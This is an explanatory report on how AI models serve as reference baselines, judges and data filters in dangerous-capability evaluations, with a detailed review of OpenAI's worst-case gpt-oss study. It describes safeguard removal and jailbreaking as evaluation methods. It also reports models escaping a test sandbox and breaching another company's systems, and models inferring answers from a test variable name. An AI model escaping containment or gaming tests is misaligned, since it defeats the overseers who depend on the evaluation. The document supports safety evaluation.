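# Using frontier AI models as reference baselines and judges in dangerous-capability evaluations

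## What these evaluations measure and why models were brought in

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what severe harm an artificial intelligence (AI) model could cause itself or enable a person to cause. Developers and outside evaluators run most of these tests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls them frontier capability assessments and also includes radiological and nuclear weapons and some advanced autonomous behaviour. Alignment tests, by contrast, check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, points out that a well-behaved model can still be dangerous because it may obediently help a malicious user.

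Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, now have several roles in these tests. Evaluators assess the risk of one, the tested model, and use others to supply a score for comparison, grade its answers, or separate hazardous material from harmless material.

### From a score to a decision

Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework* for severe risks, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" capability until the company has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In biology, High means roughly that the model can meaningfully help novices create a known severe threat. Critical means that it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous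 new one, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without a human.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated Astra, the company's September flagship, High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI encrypted the saved versions of the model and monitored all of the model's tool use inside the company. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI had also delayed the release because of Astra's cyber capability.

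Developers often act before the evidence is conclusive. OpenAI describes Astra's biology rating as a precaution that laboratory studies might overturn. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic describing its stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 as "precautionary and provisional".

### Harmless stand-ins for harmful acts

Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon and count how many succeed, so they test steps on the way to harm, usually in a harmless version. CSIS describes the route as a ladder leading to a gate, the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor. Money, training, materials and equipment are rungs the actor may already have, and a model can add some of the missing ones. For instance, it can explain uranium enrichment but not supply centrifuges. The same model may therefore help a novice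 little and a state laboratory a good deal.

A well-known proxy is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks. Its 322 questions are about troubleshooting laboratory experiments, such as working out what went wrong with a culture and what to try next. The makers left out a small portion of virology that they judged too hazardous, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. OpenAI uses a less direct proxy when it tests for Critical capability. In one task, Astra had to predict how single changes to SHP2, a well-studied human protein, would affect the protein's function. SHP2 poses no threat, but OpenAI thinks the same skill could help someone design a more harmful pathogen.

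Cyber tests can come closer to reality because real attacks also happen in software, but that realism can make them dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. CSIS concludes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks or advanced laboratories and should not try to.

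Any such stand-in raises questions of reliability and validity. Reliability is whether repeating a measurement gives the same result. When SecureBio ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the VCT at least ten times in April 2026, the score was very steady at 52.0%, give or take 0.3 points. Validity is whether the test measures the right thing, which repetition cannot establish. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) illustrates this with the many people who cannot name the capital of Laos but will pick it out of a list of four cities. Similarly, finding an error planted in a published protocol does not show that a model can rescue a real failed experiment.

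Validity can also fail for mundane reasons. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test partly because some interim versions of its models had inferred the number of correct answers from a variable name in the test software.

### Compared with what, and how hard the evaluator tries

A raw score is evidence about risk only when it is compared with a baseline. Uplift is how much better a person performs with the model than with a stated alternative. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

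Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing tools already make possible. If people can already download several models that explain a procedure well, one more adds little risk. Reflection, a developer of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), applied this standard in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It compared its model Beam with 12 other open models and rated Beam "Limited" in all four of its risk categories, including biological weapons. OpenAI had also compared its open-weight gpt-oss models with existing models in a 2025 study.

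Absolute risk is measured against a fixed threshold, regardless of what else is available. OpenAI's indicative threshold on the VCT is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and it applies to each model no matter how many others have already passed it.

The two standards can lead to different conclusions about the same result. On the 107 text-only questions of a newer version of the VCT, Beam scored 52% and human experts 21.1%. That result is striking compared with the experts' score, but Beam only tied for third among the 13 models, so by the marginal standard it added little to what was already available.

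Any comparison also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing power an evaluator uses to bring out a model's full ability. Reflection, for example, ran each model at its highest reasoning effort and allowed it up to 65,536 tokens (word fragments) per call. Too little elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so OpenAI treats its own results as a lower bound on what Astra can do.

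Refusals distort scores in the same direction. On a 60-question test of tacit laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, under the 80% threshold, but it had declined many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, above the threshold. Because refusals can change a result this much, evaluators ask for a helpful-only model, a version without the trained refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the safeguarded version of that model refused to design genetic sequences that would evade the screening of DNA orders, while the helpful-only version set a new high score on the task.

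### When models passed the experts

Human experts were the natural comparison, and for some tests they still are, but they are hard to find. To build the VCT, SecureBio recruited virologists by email and at a scientific conference. 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions, of which 322 remained after review, editing and a check that non-experts could not find the answers by searching the web. Other virologists then had to answer the questions to provide the human baseline. OpenAI, in its account of Astra's tests, says that group had 36 people. For two other biology tests, it relied on 19 and 12 scientists. With 12 people, an 80th-percentile threshold depends on the scores of the best two or three.

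Models have since outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. A random guess on a ten-statement question has about a one in a thousand chance of being correct. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialties. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. SecureBio found that a model first outscored the median expert in February 2024.

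The lead has grown since. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 54% in mid-2026, and in September OpenAI published SecureBio's figure for Astra, 57.8%, the highest SecureBio had observed. That figure excludes the questions Astra refused. In OpenAI's own run, Astra scored 55.78% with refusals counted as wrong and 63.11% with refusals counted as right, so even on a multiple-choice test the score depends on how refusals are counted.

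The lead is harder to interpret. SecureBio sees it as a kind of wisdom of the crowd. In its view, the answer key records a consensus among a few virologists, and models trained on the whole field's writing identify that consensus better than any one virologist does. Its staff also noticed that AI models consistently disagreed with the key on a few questions, and began to ask how to measure progress once expert knowledge "stops being a reliable yardstick".

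Human baselines also have a practical limit. When every model beats the baseline, it cannot show which release would change anything, but another model's score can. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, all 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61% on a test about dangerous human pathogens, above the expert reference of 31%. In a late-2025 survey of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that follows AI companies' safety practices, listed model baselines beside human ones in the biology tests of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

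Human experts are still a useful baseline. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41.36%, below the 54% that marks the 80th percentile of 19 scientists.

Evaluators also ran short of people to mark written answers, which, unlike multiple-choice answers, need a marker. They now give most of this work to a judge, a language model that scores or classifies text according to instructions. The judge usually works from a rubric, the written criteria for a good answer. World-Class Biology, another SecureBio test, has 96 open questions whose rubrics specify what an answer must and must not contain. Reflection ran 13 models through it three times each, producing 3,744 answers, and had three judge models vote on them. By contrast, when SecureBio examined GPT-5.5 by hand, three of its scientists managed about 22 hours of conversation with the model. People are still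 needed to produce expert labels, which are scores that qualified humans give to a sample of answers so that the evaluator can check the judge.

### The two jobs in a small invented evaluation

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model, N, would help a beginner rescue a failed virus culture. Specialists write 115 questions about a harmless virus. A harmfulness filter, here a language model told what counts as hazardous, removes 15, leaving 100. Each question has a rubric, one of which says that a good answer must name contaminated growth medium as the cause and must not advise warming the cells. N and a reference model, R, which anyone can already download, each answer all 100 questions in writing. A judge marks each answer pass or fail against its rubric. N gets 62 passes and R gets 55.

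Model R is the baseline. It scored 55 and N scored seven points higher, which may look like a small marginal risk. If the evaluator had instead fixed a threshold of 50 in advance, both models would be over it.

But both scores came from the judge. Suppose two virologists mark the answers again and find that the judge wrongly passed nine of N's answers and two of R's. The true scores are then both 53, and there is no gap. If the judge had instead wrongly passed nine answers from each model, the gap of seven would remain, but R's true score would be 46, below the threshold. An error in judging can therefore make the marginal result, the absolute result or both wrong, depending on how it changes each model's score.

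### Three forms of circularity

Evidence about a model is circular when it depends on that model, or on another that is likely to share its errors. The first form arises when the baseline is itself a model. Reflection's "Limited" rating means that Beam does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The rating is reassuring only if someone has judged those models correctly. Once Beam is released, the next developer can use it as a baseline too.

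In the second form, the grader is a model. The three judges in the *Beam Model Technical Report* were Kimi K2.6, GPT-OSS-120B and a compressed version of GLM-5.2. All three models were also in the comparison group, so each judge voted on answers from its own model. This allows self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own or its family's output higher than the quality warrants, although a majority vote limits one judge's influence. Specialised models can cause a similar problem. OpenAI retired a DNA-design test that treated the predictions of BPNet, a biology model, as the truth. The company expected it to become harder to tell real skill in a new model from imitation of BPNet's mistakes.

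In the third form, the developer's own model helps make the case for its own safety or that of a closely related model. It might search for flaws, review the monitoring logs or draft part of the risk report. A mild version is already routine. To measure how well Astra resists attempts to trick it into harmful answers, OpenAI used hostile prompts from attacker models, including its own GPT-Red. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not helped produce Astra's training data, which is a sensible precaution. But if an attacker and Astra share a blind spot, the attacker will not find it, and Astra's refusal rate will look the same as that of a model without the weakness.

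## Choosing a reference model and measuring against it

The choice of reference model determines what an evaluator can learn from the comparison. If the reference is a stronger model that its developer has already judged to be below a risk threshold, a weaker model should be below the threshold too. The best models that anyone can download are useful for assessing marginal risk, because attackers already have access to them. Comparison with the developer's previous model shows what has changed since the last assessment, and so whether the existing safeguards are still enough. A search tool built on an existing model gives an idea of how much more that model can do with web access.

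The answers can conflict, because a model can be well under the ceiling and still be the most capable one available for download. OpenAI had to consider that possibility in August 2025, before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, and used several kinds of reference at once.

### The gpt-oss study

Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot monitor its use or withdraw it, and anyone with some skill can train away its refusals. Testing only the version OpenAI planned to release would therefore have understated the danger. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible and tested the result.

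They called this malicious fine-tuning. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost nothing. They then trained separate versions for biology, with a web browser, and for cybersecurity, with a computer terminal. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

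In biology, the ceiling was a helpful-only version of o3, which OpenAI had judged below its High threshold. Without refusals, o3 was a stand-in for what an attacker could get from a closed model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues used the ordinary o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

The open-weight references were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. At first, OpenAI mainly considered DeepSeek. It added the other two when they came out partway through the work, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). None of the three received malicious fine-tuning or a browser. To estimate what a browser would add, Wallace and colleagues also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search tool apparently built on DeepSeek R1.

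In biology, the researchers also compared models with human scores, though "expert level" meant something different on each test. On the tacit-knowledge test it was 80%, the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question, while an individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. It was 54% on ProtocolQA, a test of faulty laboratory protocols, and 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, a new test built from unpublished protocols that scientists had used themselves. For long-form questions about biological threats, the researchers had only a rough figure of 20%. They had no human baseline in cybersecurity, but expected a professional to solve most of the challenges.

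### Results, test by test

Wallace and colleagues published their biology scores as bar charts, with the 95% confidence intervals drawn on the bars and no bounds printed. The Paper Notes summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* lists the heights of the bars. On OpenAI's internal tests, in per cent, they were:

| Test | Worst-case gpt-oss | Helpful-only o3 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 Thinking | Experts |
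|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 75.7 | 76.9 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 80 |
| Long-form threat questions | 71.5 | 72.0 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 36.4 |

On tacit knowledge, gpt-oss and o3 scored almost the same. The paper's text puts gpt-oss one point ahead, but its summary and OpenAI's model card put o3 ahead. The card covers the release version of gpt-oss and the paper a near-final one, so small differences are expected. On the long-form questions, the differences between gpt-oss and all three open-weight models were within noise.

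The two troubleshooting tests separated the models more clearly. On ProtocolQA, o3 led by 11 points and gpt-oss was slightly better than DeepSeek. If each of the 108 questions counts as one independent trial, a score of 28.2% has a margin of about 8.5 points either way. On TroubleshootingBench, Wallace and colleagues found gpt-oss significantly better than the open-weight models, before and after the malicious fine-tuning. The same rough calculation gives a margin of about 12 points for this test's 52 questions, which is more than gpt-oss's seven-point lead. The significance must come from a narrower calculation, perhaps one based on repeated attempts at the same questions. If so, the result shows that gpt-oss is better on these 52 questions, but is weaker evidence that it would be better on similar ones.

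SecureBio's four external tests gave different results. The VCT here is a text-only version with 101 questions, because gpt-oss cannot read images. The summary has no o3 score for it.

| Test | Worst-case gpt-oss | Helpful-only o3 | DeepSeek R1-0528, no browser | Perplexity Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text only | 36.4 | – | 40.7 | 44.8 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.6 | 49.0 | 44.1 | 50.6 |
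| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.8 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 44.3 |
| World-Class Biology | 47.9 | 54.8 | 26.7 | 43.1 |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the worst-case model was on average similar to o3 and about three to five points better than DeepSeek with browsing. The figures fit that description on three of the tests, but on the VCT both forms of DeepSeek were ahead. A gap of eight points on 101 questions is not decisive. SecureBio also set the models longer design tasks and probed them by hand. According to OpenAI, it placed the worst-case model above DeepSeek but below o3 in overall reliability and depth. It did not test Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out too late.

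Extra training achieved little in cybersecurity. The tests included capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string of text. On the professional-level challenges, the specially trained gpt-oss scored three points below o3. Neither model could complete an attack unaided on any of five simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues tried three other ways of getting more out of gpt-oss, and none added more than four points. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools or giving up on promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge.

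### From "below the reference" to "below the threshold"

The comparison with o3 supports an argument of this form: the tested model is below the reference, and the reference is below the threshold, so the tested model is below the threshold. The argument is valid if "below" means the same thing throughout. In practice, it means a lower test score in one place and a lower capability for harm in another, so the argument needs further premises linking test scores to capability for harm.

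Comparing a model with a reference first requires classifying the reference correctly. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the fine-tuning methods for OpenAI and described o3 as close to the High threshold. o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. Its classification therefore depended a good deal on that one test of 108 questions. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran the models.

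METR also asked for clear criteria for the High rating. OpenAI replied that it considers test results together with threat models, safeguards and other evidence. It later added that it had preregistered internal thresholds, but did not share them. An outsider can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on a given test, but has to trust OpenAI that o3 itself was below High. There was also little room for error, since OpenAI had begun treating its ChatGPT Agent model as High in biology only weeks earlier.

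The argument also depends on the tests ranking models by real risk. If one model scores lower than another on every relevant test, the weighting of the tests does not affect how the two models rank. Here the weighting mattered because each model led on some tests. Across the four internal tests, o3's average lead was about five points, nearly all of it from ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, while gpt-oss was ahead on SecureBio's pathogen and molecular biology tests. The ranking holds only if troubleshooting is a better guide to danger than the knowledge those two SecureBio tests measure. That is plausible, because a novice's experiments will often fail and someone has to work out why, but it is a judgement about biology that evaluators cannot derive from the scores.

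Equal capability also does not always mean equal risk. OpenAI can monitor and block o3's users, but it cannot do this for a model running on someone else's computer. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark scores also leave out factors such as how easily people can run or fine-tune a model and how often it makes things up. The comparison with o3 is evidence that gpt-oss was below a capability threshold, but it does not show that releasing it was safe.

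Finally, the elicitation must not favour the reference. Let *s* be a model's measured score and *g* the points that better elicitation would add. The tested model T is truly below the reference R only if

*s*(T) + *g*(T) < *s*(R) + *g*(R).

A cautious evaluator sets *g*(R) to zero, because the developer classified the reference model based on the ability it had seen. Any ability hidden in R would be a reason to doubt that classification, not to trust T. The condition then becomes *g*(T) < *s*(R) − *s*(T), which means the reference's lead must be larger than any ability that remains hidden in the tested model. On ProtocolQA, o3 would keep its lead even if the tested model had 11 points of hidden ability, but on tacit knowledge two points would be enough to reverse the order.

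### Why unequal effort was conservative here

OpenAI put far more effort into gpt-oss than into the reference models. o3 had its refusals removed and could browse, but it received none of the additional biology training. The open-weight reference models had neither a browser nor fine-tuning, and the testers relied on jailbreak prompts to get past their refusals. These differences made gpt-oss look stronger relative to its references, so OpenAI was more likely to overestimate its danger than to underestimate it. Wallace and colleagues note that if another model still outscores gpt-oss under these conditions, it probably is more capable.

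The size of gpt-oss's lead on World-Class Biology depended on the reference. It led DeepSeek without a browser, which scored 26.7%, by 21 points, but led the Perplexity tool, which scored 43.1%, by five. Removing the references' safeguards would probably have raised their scores further. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, measured dangerous capabilities in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families before and after safeguard removal, and found a substantial increase that grew with model size.

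The same imbalance would also mislead in the other direction. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long-form threat questions because it refused to answer them, while DeepSeek, with jailbreak prompts, scored 74.4%. A developer who published only those two figures could present its model as harmless, but anyone able to remove the refusals would soon find that it wasn't. The problem is less obvious when an outside evaluator knows which prompts and tools suit the reference model but has had the new model for only a few days.

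Low reference scores are also unsafe to reuse for other purposes. DeepSeek's 26.7% was good enough for a cautious comparison with gpt-oss, but it would be badly wrong as an estimate of how dangerous DeepSeek is.

Even for gpt-oss, the elicitation may have fallen short of the worst case. Wallace and colleagues list as limitations the small training sets, the simple tools and the lack of further pre-training on the kinds of documents OpenAI had filtered out. Each adds to *g*(T), which matters most on the tests where o3 was barely ahead.

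### Rules for a fair comparison

Ideally, the evaluator compares helpful-only versions of both models. If only one model has a helpful-only version, the evaluator can use jailbreak prompts and repeated sampling on the other, and score any remaining refusals both ways, as OpenAI did with Astra. To argue that a new model is less capable than its reference, the evaluator should compare the top of the new model's range with the bottom of the reference's.

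Some refusals are hard to spot. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as one of the reference models for CWM, an open-weight coding model. In several security challenges, gpt-oss gave general advice on how to proceed without openly declining or taking any of the steps. An automatic scorer records that as a lack of ability. Meta thinks this behavior may help explain why gpt-oss solved none of the hardest challenges in one test.

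Both models should also have the same tools, or the evaluator should run each model with and without them. A browser raised gpt-oss's score on tacit knowledge by about eight points but lowered its VCT score by four, so the evaluator can't apply a standard correction. A model with a browser may also look up the answers. Wallace and colleagues blocked websites that contained solutions, along with any page that included a challenge's hidden text. The evaluator should also make sure that the test software has not weakened the reference model's performance. Meta ran all three of its reference models on common capability benchmarks to check this.

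For sampling, the number of attempts, the token limit and the time limit should match. Cyber evaluators often report pass@*k*, the share of challenges that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, because a real attacker can try again. Wallace and colleagues modelled it as

pass@*k* = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)),

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and *α* reflects how far the attempts resemble one another. If *p* is 10% and the attempts are independent (*α* = 1), 12 attempts give 72%. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so that *α* is 0.5, they give 31%. Either way, comparing one model's pass@12 with another's pass@1 would be meaningless. From this formula, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. An attacker searching public code in private could afford that many, but one trying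 to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

Confidence intervals need careful reading because they can cover different sources of uncertainty. Meta says its intervals account for both the limited number of questions in the test and the variation in a model's answers between runs. In the gpt-oss cyber tests, the researchers resampled only the attempts at each challenge, so their intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of challenges. These intervals also run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which would normally make them 90% intervals, although the paper labels them 95%.

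Overlapping intervals do not show that two models are equal. Suppose a tested model answers 30 of 108 questions correctly and its reference model answers 42, which is close to the real result on ProtocolQA. The scores are 27.8% and 38.9%, and their 95% intervals, roughly 19 to 36 and 30 to 48, overlap. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the difference of −11.1 points would have an interval from about −24 to +1, so the evaluator could not rule out a tie.

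But both models answered the same questions, so the evaluator can compare them question by question. Say that both were right on 24, only the tested model on 6, only the reference on 18, and neither on 60. The questions on which the models agree cancel out, and the standard error of the difference is

√(6 + 18 − (6 − 18)²/108) / 108 ≈ 4.4 percentage points.

The interval for the difference is now about −20 to −2.5 points, so the tested model is below the reference on this test. The result is still fragile, because three more points from better elicitation would bring the interval up to zero. If 13 of the tested model's wrong answers were refusals and the evaluator counted them as right, its score would rise to 39.8%, just above the reference.

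Claims that two models are equally capable need a stricter standard. Almost any two similar models will score "within noise" of each other on a 20-question test, so a weak test makes it easy to claim that a release adds nothing. The evaluator should decide beforehand how large an increase would matter, then show that the whole interval for the difference falls below that margin. Wallace and colleagues set no such margin. They describe their estimate of marginal risk as noisy and conclude that gpt-oss may add slightly to biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier, which is about as much as the data can support.

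### Where OpenAI's models shaped the evidence

OpenAI's own models had a part in nearly every stage of the gpt-oss study:

- **Reference.** o3 was the ceiling in biology and the only reference in cybersecurity.
- **Answer grader.** GPT-4o marked the ProtocolQA answers. o1-preview marked the long-form threat questions, after OpenAI had checked its agreement with a biosecurity expert and adjusted the rubric.
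- **Data filter.** OpenAI removed hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data with filters that it had developed for GPT-4o.
- **Maker of training items.** o3 inserted errors into laboratory protocols so that gpt-oss could practise finding them. A precursor of o3 supplied worked solutions for one of the cyber experiments.
- **Maker of the blocklist.** o3 searched for the websites that contained solutions to the cyber challenges.
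- **Analyst of transcripts.** A model classifier, which the paper does not name, found that the cyber version of gpt-oss made no attempt to browse in 74% of cases and gained something useful from browsing in only 4%.

o3's double role as teacher and yardstick is the most awkward of these. gpt-oss practised on the kinds of error that o3 produced. If o3 tends to miss some kind of mistake, gpt-oss had no practice at finding it either, and a more varied set might have raised its score. That would increase *g*(T) on ProtocolQA, the test on which the classification of o3 itself depended.

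People outside OpenAI provided some checks. Scientists wrote the questions for TroubleshootingBench, and SecureBio ran its own tests. METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 11. But METR could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review.

### Practice in 2026

The ceiling argument mostly no longer works for OpenAI's own flagship models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.2 Thinking, the previous model in the series, as the main comparison. That comparison shows what has changed, but it doesn't show that the new model is safe if the previous one was already dangerous. By July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) was treating all three models in a new family, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Scoring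 below such a model is weak evidence that a model is under the threshold. The case for release then depends on safeguards, which a company can maintain on its own servers but not on weights it has released publicly.

Developers of open-weight models still depend on reference models, mostly to argue about marginal risk. Meta compared CWM with Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b and its own Llama 4 Maverick. It gave each model the same 65,536-token output limit and used the settings recommended by that model's developer. On Cybench, a public set of 40 security challenges, CWM solved 10 within ten attempts each, while the reference models solved between 7 and 11. No model fully broke into any of ten practice machines. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous cyber knowledge, CWM scored 63.6% (±2.2 points), between gpt-oss-120b at 61.4% and Qwen3-Coder at 69.0%.

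Meta's approach is more even-handed than OpenAI's, and for that reason less cautious. Meta did no malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that the attacker is not an expert in developing language models. Its conclusion therefore holds only if fine-tuning would not help CWM much more than it would help the reference models. Larger models gained more in tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, which offers some support, since CWM has 32 billion parameters and Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion. But those tests used different model families, and CWM specializes in code. Meta has said it intends to explore fine-tuning in future evaluations.

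All three of Meta's reference models dated from 2025, although the report is from May 2026. For a marginal claim, older references are usually the cautious choice, because stronger models have since become available and CWM would stand out even less among them. Reflection compared Beam with a wider range of models, so its result depends less on any single one.

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, stayed closer to OpenAI's method when it released its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company compared fine-tuned versions that comply with harmful requests with existing open-weight models, and found no new uplift on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tasks. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling, one of them for these dangers. The report gives no scores and does not name the reference models, so readers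 cannot repeat the comparison or judge how close it was.

However, Thinking Machines treats the comparison as only part of the decision. It calls a finding that a model does not advance the frontier "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make an existing danger easier to exploit. A model could match its references on every test and still make the same capability available to more people, for instance by running on cheaper hardware.

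## When the reference model changes or was misjudged

OpenAI cleared gpt-oss partly because it scored below o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold. If OpenAI misjudged o3, the comparison shows only that gpt-oss is less capable than a dangerous model. Using the best model already available as the reference creates a different problem. Even if every judgment is correct, each release can raise the baseline for the next.

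### How one wrong verdict spreads

Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 70. A developer tests model A with poor tools, records 66 and clears it, although a skilled attacker could get it to score 74. The developer then trains a smaller model, B, on A's answers. B scores 65 on the same tests, and because this is below A's score, the developer clears it without a full assessment. Another company's model, C, scores 64, and the company clears it by comparison with B. If better tools would add eight points to every score, B could reach 73 and C could reach 72. All three models are therefore dangerous, even though the companies were right that B is weaker than A and C is weaker than B.

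The step from A to B is normal practice. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI ordinarily adds no safety measures for a model it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one it found to be below High, unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

Borrowing a verdict also removes a chance to catch the mistake. Suppose models A, B and C are all dangerous, and a full assessment misses a dangerous model one time in ten. Three teams working independently would miss all three models one time in a thousand, but if B and C borrow A's verdict, the chance of missing all three rises to one in ten. Real teams share tests and tools, so their errors overlap and separate assessments help less than this example suggests.

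A chain of comparisons already exists. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, and Meta and Reflection later used gpt-oss as one of their references for CWM and Beam. Meta and Reflection were mainly arguing that their models added little to what people could already download. That argument would still hold if OpenAI had misjudged o3, because gpt-oss is available either way. But the error would undermine any further inference that CWM or Beam is safe.

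Verdicts can change quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. OpenAI had tightened its monitoring of Astra in the meantime as a precaution. Other cases stay unclear for longer. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling out that level of capability was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

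Such borderline models are appealing references because the closer a reference is to the threshold, the more models will score below it. But the verdict on the reference itself is also more likely to be wrong near the threshold.

### Seven small steps to a dangerous model

Suppose every verdict is accurate, the danger threshold is 70, the best existing model scores 50, and a rule allows any release that scores up to three points above the best. If each developer uses the full allowance, successive releases score 53, 56, 59, 62, 65, 68 and 71. The seventh is over the threshold, although each release scored only three points higher than the one before. Three points is well within the margin of error of many of the tests in the gpt-oss study.

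In general, if the best score starts at *B* and each release adds *m* points, release number *n* scores *B* + *nm*. It passes a threshold *T* once *n* is greater than (*T* − *B*)/*m*, which here is 6.7. A stricter rule only delays this. With an allowance of one point, the 21st release would pass 70, and a dozen developers each releasing two models a year could reach 21 releases in under a year.

Measurement error can raise the baseline even if no model improves. If ten models all have a true score of 50, and their measurements have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of three points, the highest measured score will be about 54.6 on average. A developer that takes this as the best existing score could then release a model with a measured score of 57.6.

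Wallace and colleagues warned of this kind of drift in the gpt-oss paper. They wrote that open-weight developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could push the frontier to High or Critical "even without any clear step change improvements". They also thought that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They found that gpt-oss itself might add slightly to biological capability. A developer can reasonably accept such a result once, but these small additions accumulate over a series of releases.

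### OpenAI's clause on other developers

OpenAI's framework uses a fixed baseline for its biology threshold and a moving one for safeguards. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Later releases don't change that baseline, so a model stays High even if competitors catch up.

But a competitor's release can change what OpenAI does about a High model. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also:

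- judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledge the change;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision when OpenAI introduced it in April 2025. OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", but it is easy to meet if the other developer has almost no safeguards. The condition on overall risk offers more protection, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met, and a series of small reductions in safeguards could each pass.

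OpenAI also considers other companies' models in its ordinary reviews. When its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it takes into account the baseline risk from competitors' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The framework does not require the three conditions for this step.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) promised to revise the framework, but OpenAI still used the April 2025 version to classify Astra in September.

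### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety rules apply only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. An appendix to the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* lets a developer skip some requirements if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" on a particular risk.

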